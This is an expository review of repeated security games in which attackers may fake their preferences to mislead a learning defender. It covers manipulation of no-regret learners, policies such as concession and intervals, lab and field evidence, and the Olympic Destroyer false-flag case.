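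Suppose the follower's squared deviations from honesty can total at most C over T rounds. It can shift every action by about √(C/T), which makes it look exactly like a slightly different type. A leader that can't tell the two types apart will misjudge at least one of them by about √(C/T) in every round. The leader's loss grows with the square of its error, so it loses about C/T per round and C in total. Improving the leader's ability to distinguish similar types doesn't help, because the follower then has more reason to imitate one of them.

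Even without manipulation, the leader's observations are noisy. After t rounds, the squared error from noise is about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T over T rounds. The larger of these two losses sets the minimum regret mentioned earlier.

A simple rule achieves this minimum up to a constant factor. The leader averages all its past observations, after correcting each one for the effect of its earlier estimates, and keeps the result within the known range of types. The leader doesn't need to know the budget. Averaging works because each observation counts for less as the record grows, so by round 100 a manipulated action has a weight of about 1/100.

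In Güçlü and colleagues' example of helpful manipulation, the leader uses a much cruder rule that relies only on the latest observation. The follower's true type is either −1 or 1. When it is 1, the leader's estimate averages about 0.46 without manipulation. The follower wants the leader to believe its type is 3, so it pushes the estimate up, towards the true value. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the estimate rises to about 0.48, and the leader's average regret falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01, the manipulation harms the leader more than the better estimate helps, and regret rises to 0.1546.

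The benefit is only about 0.3%, and it arises because the leader uses a bad rule. With the averaging rule and no manipulation, the leader's average regret would fall towards zero. On this evidence, a defender has little reason to welcome manipulation.

An attacker with a small budget can do more damage in a security game, where the defender learns from choices between targets instead of small shifts in a number. In the A/B search, the defender starts by covering A with probability 1/2. If the attacker makes a single false attack on B, the defender concludes that the tipping point is below 1/2 and never searches above it again. If the defender knows that the attacker will make at most k false attacks, it can repeat each trial 2k + 1 times and use the majority result. With k = 5, the earlier search's ten trials would take 110 rounds.

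### Does learning help against a fully strategic attacker?

Albert and colleagues argue that learning usually helps the leader, even if nothing limits the follower's patience or ability to lie, and that pricing is an exception. In their model, the leader knows the probability of each follower type and commits to a policy that chooses each round's strategy based on the follower's earlier actions. The follower knows this policy, keeps the same type for all T rounds, and values later rounds as much as the leader does. They call learning effective if the leader ends up treating some types differently and earns more than it would by repeating the best single strategy.

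One of their examples is a security game with one guard and two targets. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack and 0 otherwise. There are two equally likely types of attacker. One gets 1 for a successful attack on the first target and 1/2 for the second, and the other has these values reversed. If the defender has to play the same coverage in every round, it can't average more than 0.5.

With two rounds, the best policy averages 0.562. The defender can achieve this by covering both targets equally in the first round, then raising coverage to 5/8 on whichever target the attacker hit. An attacker who prefers the first target and honestly attacks it in both rounds gets 1/2 and then 3/8. If it attacks the second target first, it gets only 1/4, but then gets 5/8 from its preferred target, which is now less protected. Both plans total 7/8, so a slightly smaller increase in coverage makes honesty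 strictly better for the attacker. The defender averages 1/2 in the first round and 5/8 in the second.

Once the defender knows the attacker's type, it would do best with a coverage of 2/3, but it deliberately holds back because an attacker who expected that coverage would lie. With more rounds, the defender can use more of what it learns, and its average rises to 0.571, 0.583 and 0.588 for three, four and five rounds. With five rounds, it gets about half of the improvement it would get from knowing the type at the start and playing the SSE.

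The defender's gain from learning depends on whether it can commit in advance to how it will respond to an attack. In the equilibrium of the two-round A/B game, the defender gained nothing from the data because the attacker lied half the time. If the defender could commit to slightly less than 2/3 coverage on the target the attacker had just hit, both types would be honest, and the defender's total loss would fall from 1 to just over 5/6. Without commitment, the defender would raise that coverage to 3/4 after an honest attack, so the attacker wouldn't attack honestly.

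To show that such gains are common, Albert and colleagues look for a group of types that meets two conditions. Under the best single strategy, no action that is optimal for a type in the group may be optimal for a type outside it, and the leader must have a strategy that works better against the group alone. The leader then plays the best single strategy until the last round and adjusts it only if every earlier action fitted the group. A type outside the group could benefit from the adjustment only by taking worse actions in every earlier round, so with enough rounds it would lose more than it gained by lying. The pricing game doesn't meet these conditions because, at the best price, one type of buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing.

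They prove that in random games the chance of finding no such group falls roughly in proportion to the number of follower types. This holds if no single action is best for the leader whatever the follower does, and if the follower's payoffs don't systematically favour one action. They checked 100 random games for each of several sizes. With five actions for each side, the test succeeded in 40 games with two types and 71 with five types. When the follower had 15 actions, it succeeded in 73 games with two types and 98 with five.

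Learning can also help in games that fail the test. If the seller in the pricing example can charge only 22, 40 or 61, the best fixed strategy is a lottery between 22 and 61 with an average price of 35, which earns about 23.3 per round. The seller does better by asking for 61 first and offering the lottery only after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 in total by paying 61 in both rounds. If it refuses first and then buys at the average lottery price of 35, it gains only 61, so it buys at once. The seller then averages about 26.2, which is less than the 32 it could earn if it could charge 96.

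The theorem shows that learning usually helps, but not by how much. Its policy uses the data only in the last round, so the gain per round could be tiny. In simulations of random games with ten leader actions, five follower actions and two follower types, the best single strategy gave the leader 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best policies for two and three rounds averaged 0.93 and 0.95. These increases include gains from commitment as well as learning, because even a leader who already knows the follower's type can benefit from promising later rewards for cooperating now. The games were also not security games, so a defender can't use them to estimate its own gain.

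Computing the best policy is slow. It took about an hour for four rounds, and the program found no solution within three hours for five rounds. A simpler policy, which learns for three rounds and then keeps the same strategy, did just as well where the researchers could compare the two. For seven rounds, it averaged 0.96 and took about 75 minutes to compute.

Albert and colleagues also compare learning with asking the follower for its type. In the two-target security game, asking doesn't help the defender, who gets 0.5 with or without the report. The attacker can lie about its type without lowering its payoff, and can still attack whichever target it likes. A false attack, by contrast, lowers the attacker's payoff in that round. In general, if some set of offers would make every type strictly prefer to be honest, a leader who learns from actions over enough rounds can do almost as well as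 one who asks in a single round, and sometimes much better.

All of this assumes the defender has reliable probabilities for the attacker types. Albert and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Santiago Balseiro and colleagues, who studied a leader that wants the best guarantee against a set of possible distributions. Under fairly general conditions, that leader can do no better than a fixed strategy. A defender can therefore expect to gain from learning if it trusts its probabilities, but often not if it plans for the worst case.

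### Why a defender with low regret can still be manipulated

A defender without a prior could use a no-regret algorithm, which keeps average regret close to zero whatever the opponent does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews these methods for repeated games in general. The players in these games usually move at the same time, so the attacker doesn't see the day's coverage before attacking. A standard example is exponential weights, in which the learner chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with what that action would have earned so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its average regret after T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T). For one guard, two targets and payoffs that differ by at most 1, this is about 0.017 after 10,000 rounds.

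Regret is defined differently here, as the gap between the algorithm's payoff and that of the best single action against the same sequence of attacks. It ignores how the attacker would have responded to that action. Whatever mixture of targets the attacker has chosen, some fixed assignment of guards would have earned at least the maximin utility on average, so in the long run the defender gets at least that much. This guarantee holds even if the attacker changes its behaviour without warning. Such a change can push a defender who takes the attack data at face value well below the maximin utility.

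But the defender may get nothing beyond this guarantee. In the A/B game, suppose the attacker hits A 49% of the time and B 51% of the time. The algorithm learns to guard B because the attacker hits it slightly more often. The attacker then succeeds every time it hits A, for an average payoff of 1.47 per round, and the defender loses an average of 0.49. The defender has almost no regret, because no fixed placement would have done better against these attacks. Yet it would lose only 0.25 per round if it could announce to an honest attacker that it would guard A 3/4 of the time and B 1/4 of the time.

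The attacker now has the advantage of committing first. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, an opponent can always get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the payoff the opponent would get by committing to its best strategy and having the learner respond optimally, which is 3/2 in the A/B game. The opponent can't average more than this in the long run if the learner has only two actions or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

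With three actions, the opponent can do better. Hartline gives an example in which the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. The opponent's payoff is listed first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. To get more, it plays Up for the first half of the game, which teaches the learner to play Left, and then switches to Down. Left soon loses its small lead, and the learner moves to Right, because Middle's total payoff is still very low from the first half. The opponent gets 2 in almost every remaining round and averages about 1 over the whole game. The learner ends with about 0 in total and no regret, since no single column would have earned more.

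The example works against any algorithm that mostly plays the action with the best cumulative record, including exponential weights. The learner earns about 0, as it would have if the opponent had played its Stackelberg strategy, so the opponent's gain doesn't make the learner worse off. However, the learner could have earned 1 per round in the second half by playing Middle.

A stricter standard, called swap regret, measures this missed chance. For each action, it compares how the learner did in the rounds when it chose that action with how another action would have done in those rounds. In the example, the learner has large swap regret for playing Right. An algorithm with low swap regret would quickly move from Right to Middle, and the opponent's plan would fail. One such algorithm runs a separate copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action and combines their outputs, though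 its regret can be up to k times as large.

Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. In the A/B game, this limit still leaves the attacker with 3/2 and the defender with its maximin utility. Hartline shows that in some games even a little swap regret allows the opponent a large gain, so the limit can take a very long time to apply.

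An attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's can gain at most the defender's regret, which becomes negligible per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, study how large this gain can be when the learner's information is noisy. Their example is a goalkeeper who learns from the past penalties of a kicker who knows the learning rule. Even with noise, an opponent can gain a total of order √T over T rounds, the same order as without noise, if the learner uses the usual learning rate and the game and the noise meet certain conditions. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 in total, or 0.01 per round, leaving aside constant factors.

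The results on swap regret have a more serious limitation for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, because they cover games in which the opponent faces a learner with fixed, known payoffs. Hartline notes that when players have private types, low swap regret is not enough to prevent manipulation, and the learner needs a stronger guarantee.

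## When does suspicion cost more than it saves?

A defender who allows for deception may be facing an honest attacker. In the random-attack game, for example, always guarding target 1 gives the defender a utility of 10 against a deceptive attacker but −45 against one who really does choose at random. Most of the experiments leave out this pairing. In their tests of faked rationality, Nguyen and colleagues matched the face-value defender with both honest and deceptive attackers, but the deception-aware defender only with deceptive ones.

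### Is the attacker careless or pretending?

Nguyen and colleagues don't work out what a defender should do when it isn't sure whether the attacker is deceptive, but their game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the attacker is a rational deceiver with probability p and otherwise picks its target by tossing a coin. The deceiver knows the defender's policy, chooses either to attack at random or to attack target 1 every time, and sticks to that choice.

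Let x be the coverage of target 1 after random-looking data, in which the attacks split evenly. Let y be the coverage of target 1 after rational-looking data, in which every attack is on target 1. The average utilities are then

Random attacks: defender −9.5 − 35.5x, attacker 4.5 − 4x

Attacks only on target 1: defender 30y − 20, attacker 10 − 9y

A defender that takes attack data at face value sets x = 0 and y = 1. A deceptive attacker then gets 4.5 by attacking at random and 1 by attacking target 1, so it attacks at random. The defender gets −9.5 whether or not the attacker is deceptive.

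A defender who always guards target 1 gets 10 from a deceiver and −45 from a truly random attacker. This is better than −9.5 on average if

10p − 45(1 − p) > −9.5

which means that p must be above about 0.65. The defender therefore has to be roughly two-thirds sure of deception before ignoring the data pays.

The defender can do better by making honesty worth as much to the deceiver as pretending. It still guards target 2 after random-looking data, so x = 0 and pretending is still worth 4.5. It then lowers y until the payoff from honesty, 10 − 9y, is also 4.5, which gives y = 0.61. The deceiver is now indifferent and breaks ties in the defender's favor, so it attacks target 1 every time. The defender gets −1.67 against the deceiver and still gets −9.5 against a truly random attacker. This "concession policy" does better than taking the data at face value for every positive p.

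If p is high, the defender can also make pretending less attractive by raising x. The deceiver then settles for less when it is honest, and the defender can raise y to

y = (5.5 + 4x) / 9

Each increase of 0.01 in x raises the defender's payoff by about 0.13 against a deceiver and lowers it by about 0.36 against a random attacker. The increase is worthwhile when p is above about 0.73, and the defender should then keep raising x until y reaches 1, at x = 0.875. This "tough policy" yields 10 against a deceiver and −40.6 against a random attacker.

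| Policy | x | y | Against a deceiver | Against a random attacker | Average at p = 0.5 | Average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0 | 1 | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Always guard target 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −45 | −17.5 | 4.5 |
| Concession | 0 | 0.61 | −1.67 | −9.5 | −5.6 | −2.5 |
| Tough | 0.875 | 1 | 10 | −40.6 | −15.3 | 4.9 |

The best policy depends on the probability of deception, p, but discarding the data is never best when p is below 1. Even at p = 0.9, the defender gains a little by leaving target 2 some protection when the attacks look random.

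Real data would be less clear-cut. A random attacker puts more than 60 out of 100 attacks on target 1 about 2% of the time, so a defender who wants to avoid false alarms might count anything up to 60 as random-looking. A deceiver can then make 60% of its attacks on target 1 and get 5.6 when the guard is at target 2. To make honesty equally rewarding, the defender has to lower y to 0.49, and it then gets −5.3 from the deceiver instead of −1.67. That is still well above the −11.6 it would get without the concession.

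### Rational attackers who are honest

The calculation leaves out a third kind of attacker, one who is rational but wouldn't lie even if lying would benefit it. It may not know that the defender is learning, or may not plan that far ahead. Against this attacker, a defender who takes the attack data at face value gets the full 10, while the concession policy still gives target 1 coverage of only 0.61 and gets −1.67.

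The concession therefore loses about 11.7 against an honest rational attacker and gains about 7.8 against a deceptive one. It beats face value only if deceivers make up at least 60% of the rational attackers. The tough policy loses nothing against honest rational attackers, because it gives them the same coverage as a face-value defender would. But it loses about 31 against each truly random attacker and gains 19.5 against each deceiver, so it beats face value only if there are at least 1.6 deceivers for every random attacker.

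The cognitive hierarchy model gives a rough estimate of how many attackers would deceive. With an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, about 22% of players choose at random, a third take one step, and 44% take two or more. If one-step players are honest and everyone above them deceives, the defender averages −3.0 by taking the data at face value, −3.4 with the concession policy and −1.3 with the tough policy. The estimate comes from ordinary games between volunteers, so a defender shouldn't rely on it, but the concession policy can do worse than trusting the data even when deception is this common.

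The defender loses less from mistaken suspicion in the A/B game. With two possible types, it steers the even type to B by reducing B's coverage very slightly, so it loses almost nothing if it is wrong. With three types, the defender sets A's coverage to 2/3 instead of 3/4 when type 1 reports honestly. Compared with 3/4, it loses 1/12 per attack if type 1 would have been honest anyway and gains 1/6 if type 1 would have lied, so it comes out ahead on average if more than a third of type 1 attackers would lie.

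When deceptive attacks are mixed with honest ones, the possible gains and losses in the A/B game are even smaller. Suppose the defender learns λ = 1 and suspects one attack by a rational deceiver for every five honest ones. Planning for the full range of possible true values of λ raises its coverage of A from 0.63 to 0.69. This change leaves the defender worse off by about 0.008 per attack if there is no rational attacker, and better off by at most 0.006 if there is one. Butler and colleagues gave the defender the correct share of deceptive attacks in their experiments, so they didn't measure how much a defender loses by suspecting too many.

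### Strategies that ignore attack data

A defender who ignores the attack data can't be misled by it. Gan and colleagues place their approach between trusting the attacker completely and assuming the worst possible opponent. Strategies that ignore the data also differ in how much they assume, and so in what they give up.

Maximin assumes nothing about the attacker. In the random-attack game, it gives the defender −15.2. A defender who takes the attack data at face value does better, getting −9.5 even against an attacker who only pretends to attack at random, unless that attacker later stops pretending.

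Discarding attack data can still be sensible when the defender has little of it. In the poaching game of Kar and colleagues, one existing model of the attacker did better than maximin, which ignores attack data, from the third round on in one layout of the park, but it needed all five rounds to make up its early losses. The other existing models never caught up with maximin's total in either of the two layouts where the researchers tested them. A version of the model on which PAWS was originally based did worst. Only the researchers' own model did better than maximin throughout.

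*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reports a similar result for another simple strategy, equal coverage of every target. It used attacks by human players, with 30 to 45 attacks recorded for each game. In games with 24 targets, a standard method that fits a model of the attacker and then optimises the coverage barely beat equal coverage when it had only two games to learn from. Training the model directly on the defender's resulting utility worked better. The defender therefore gives up little by ignoring a small data set, unless they have a method that works well with one.

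A defender who knows roughly what the attacker wants can do better than maximin without any attack data. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013), the defender specifies only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs. Under a given coverage, every target has a lowest and a highest possible value to the attacker. Let R be the largest of the lowest values. The attacker can get at least R, so it will never attack a target whose highest possible value is below R. The defender ignores those targets and chooses the coverage that has the best worst case over the rest.

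In the A/B game, suppose the defender knows that a successful attack on B is worth 1 to the attacker and that one on A is worth between 2 and 4. If the defender covers A with probability c, attacking A is worth at least 2(1 − c) on average and attacking B is worth c, so the attacker will prefer A whenever c is below 2/3. The defender therefore covers A with probability just under 2/3 and loses about 1/3 per attack, compared with 1/2 under maximin and 1/4 if it knew the true value of A was 3.

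The benefit of intervals depends on how much the defender can rule out. If A might be worth as little as 1 to the attacker, the attacker could be indifferent at a coverage of 1/2, and the best loss the defender can guarantee is again the maximin loss of 1/2. An attacker who lied about its payoffs would claim that A was worth 1. Intervals help most when the defender can exclude the type a liar would imitate for some reason other than past attacks, because the attacker could manipulate intervals based on those attacks.

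The strategy is easy to compute. Kiekintveld and colleagues pick a utility for the defender and calculate the least coverage that would guarantee it. Each target needs either enough coverage that an attack there would still give the defender that utility, or enough that the attacker is sure to prefer another target. A binary search then finds the highest utility that the available guards can guarantee. With 10,000 targets, this method took half as long as an exact mixed-integer program took with 300.

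Kiekintveld and colleagues also measured how much utility the defender loses through this caution. In 200 random games, they began with known attacker payoffs and then gave the defender wider and wider intervals for them. The defender's utility against the original attacker fell slightly, a loss they call the "price of robustness". Its guaranteed utility was high when the intervals were narrow. The test covers attackers whose payoffs lie inside the intervals, so it doesn't show what happens when the experts who supplied the intervals are wrong.

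A defender who uses a fixed prior needs more knowledge, because they must assign a probability to each attacker type. They then play the single coverage with the best average result. In the random-attack game, the defender guards target 2 if p is below about 0.54 and target 1 if it is higher. At p = 0.5, the defender guards target 2 and averages −14.75, compared with −5.6 under the concession policy, because a rational attacker always hits the unguarded target 1.

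However, if the deceiver can stop pretending once the defender has learned from its data, using the fixed prior is the best the defender can do in this game. Such a deceiver produces whichever data lead to the lower coverage of target 1, then attacks target 1 every time. Setting a different coverage when the attacker looks rational therefore can't help, so the data have no value and only p matters.

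Priors are also harder to obtain and use than intervals. Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that experts would have to specify many payoff distributions, and that nobody had an exact algorithm for games with continuous distributions. Replacing each distribution with an interval around its average worked better than the other methods they tested when every payoff in a range was equally likely, and slightly worse than a slower sampling method when the payoffs followed a bell curve. Treating the average payoffs as certain did badly in every case. The researchers chose the interval widths by trying eight settings and keeping the best, so a defender would have to run similar simulations first.

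### What experiments with people have measured

The players in the poaching game had little reason to deceive, but they often switched to a different kind of target after a failed attack. A suspicious defender might conclude that they were hiding their preferences, even though they were reacting to being caught.

*Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that comes closer to the repeated games of deception. It put dozens of volunteers in three scenarios where two players had exactly opposed interests and one knew something the other didn't. The informed player could use the information for an immediate gain, at the risk of revealing it, or hide it to preserve its value for later rounds.

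The information never made the informed player worse off on average, and its value fell as the number of rounds increased. Both results are consistent with the theory, although the measured values didn't always match the predicted ones. The falling value is expected if players gradually give away what they know by using it. But Jacquemet and Koessler didn't study a defender with targets to protect, so a defender can't use their results to estimate how likely an attacker is to lie, or to judge whether a deception-aware strategy would help.

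Computer security has larger experiments, but in them the defender is the one who deceives, for instance by adding decoy machines to a network, and the attacker has to decide what to believe. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues with 130 members of red teams, who attack networks professionally to test them. Participants who knew about the deception took much longer to do anything. The survey also reports that attackers targeted decoys more often than real machines.

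*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) discusses what appears to be the same experiment, the Tularosa Study. The researchers recorded the participants' keystrokes and screens, as well as the network traffic and decoy alerts a defender would see. They found that both technical and psychological deception affected how far attackers got towards the real targets.

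These experiments directly measured the time attackers lost by being suspicious, a loss the defender wanted. A suspicious defender could also lose time by checking every record before changing its patrols, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Evidence from the field

None of the defences described above appears to have been tested in the field. Their measured gains come from simulated games in which the researchers decided which attackers were deceptive.

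Poaching is the usual motivating example, but its records are poorly suited to finding deception. A poacher who avoids a valuable area to mislead the rangers leaves the same record as one who has no interest in it, or one whose snares the rangers missed. Rangers also mostly can't tell whose snares they have found, as Nguyen and colleagues note, so it is hard to check whether a particular poacher's behaviour changed after the patrols did. The existing field tests of PAWS checked its forecasts of where poachers would strike. Those forecasts can be accurate while a poacher is still behaving deceptively, so the tests don't rule out deception.

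The closest field test comes from outside security. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) study decisions, such as who should get credit, that are based on data about people's behaviour. People can change that behaviour to get the decision they want. The researchers estimate how hard each kind of behaviour is to manipulate and choose a decision rule that allows for the manipulation it will cause, even if everyone knows the rule. In a large field experiment in Kenya, their rules outperformed those from standard machine learning.

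That result supports the general idea of announcing a rule designed with manipulation in mind. The people in the study had to give something up to change their behaviour, much like an attacker who passes up good targets. But they weren't choosing where to attack, and the rule didn't have to protect anything from them. Björkegren and colleagues' experiment therefore can't show how much loss a response policy would prevent at a park or an airport.

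Real cyberattackers sometimes plant misleading data. In February 2018, a destructive program called Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Games in Pyeongchang. Within days, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, research teams had found features in it that they associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea. One feature matched the fingerprint of Lazarus, a North Korean group.

Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* explains how the security company's researchers began to doubt the match. While investigating an affected site in South Korea, they noticed that the motives and methods didn't fit Lazarus. They then checked the fingerprint by hand, feature by feature, and found that it didn't match the program's code. On Securelist, its research site, the company concluded that someone had deliberately copied a header, which records the tools used to build the file, from earlier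 Lazarus programs.

The researchers could expose this forgery because they could compare the header with the code. But in the security-game models, a deceiver attacks exactly as the imitated type would, and the defender has no other evidence. A defender with other evidence, perhaps from informants or seized equipment, might be able to tell a careless attacker from a deceptive one without the concessions that a response policy requires.

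Some investigators were suspicious from the start. On 14 February, the security firm Recorded Future warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that the mixture of unrelated code might be a false flag, and declined to name a culprit. Its caution avoided a wrong accusation but left it unable to say who was responsible. The next month, Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk, quoted in The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018), said that attribution was "getting impossible" and warned that the industry would make many mistakes.

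None of these accounts measures how much the false trail harmed the defenders or how much harm their suspicion prevented. A case like this also cannot show how often attackers plant false evidence, because investigators would record a successful forgery as an attack by the group it imitated.
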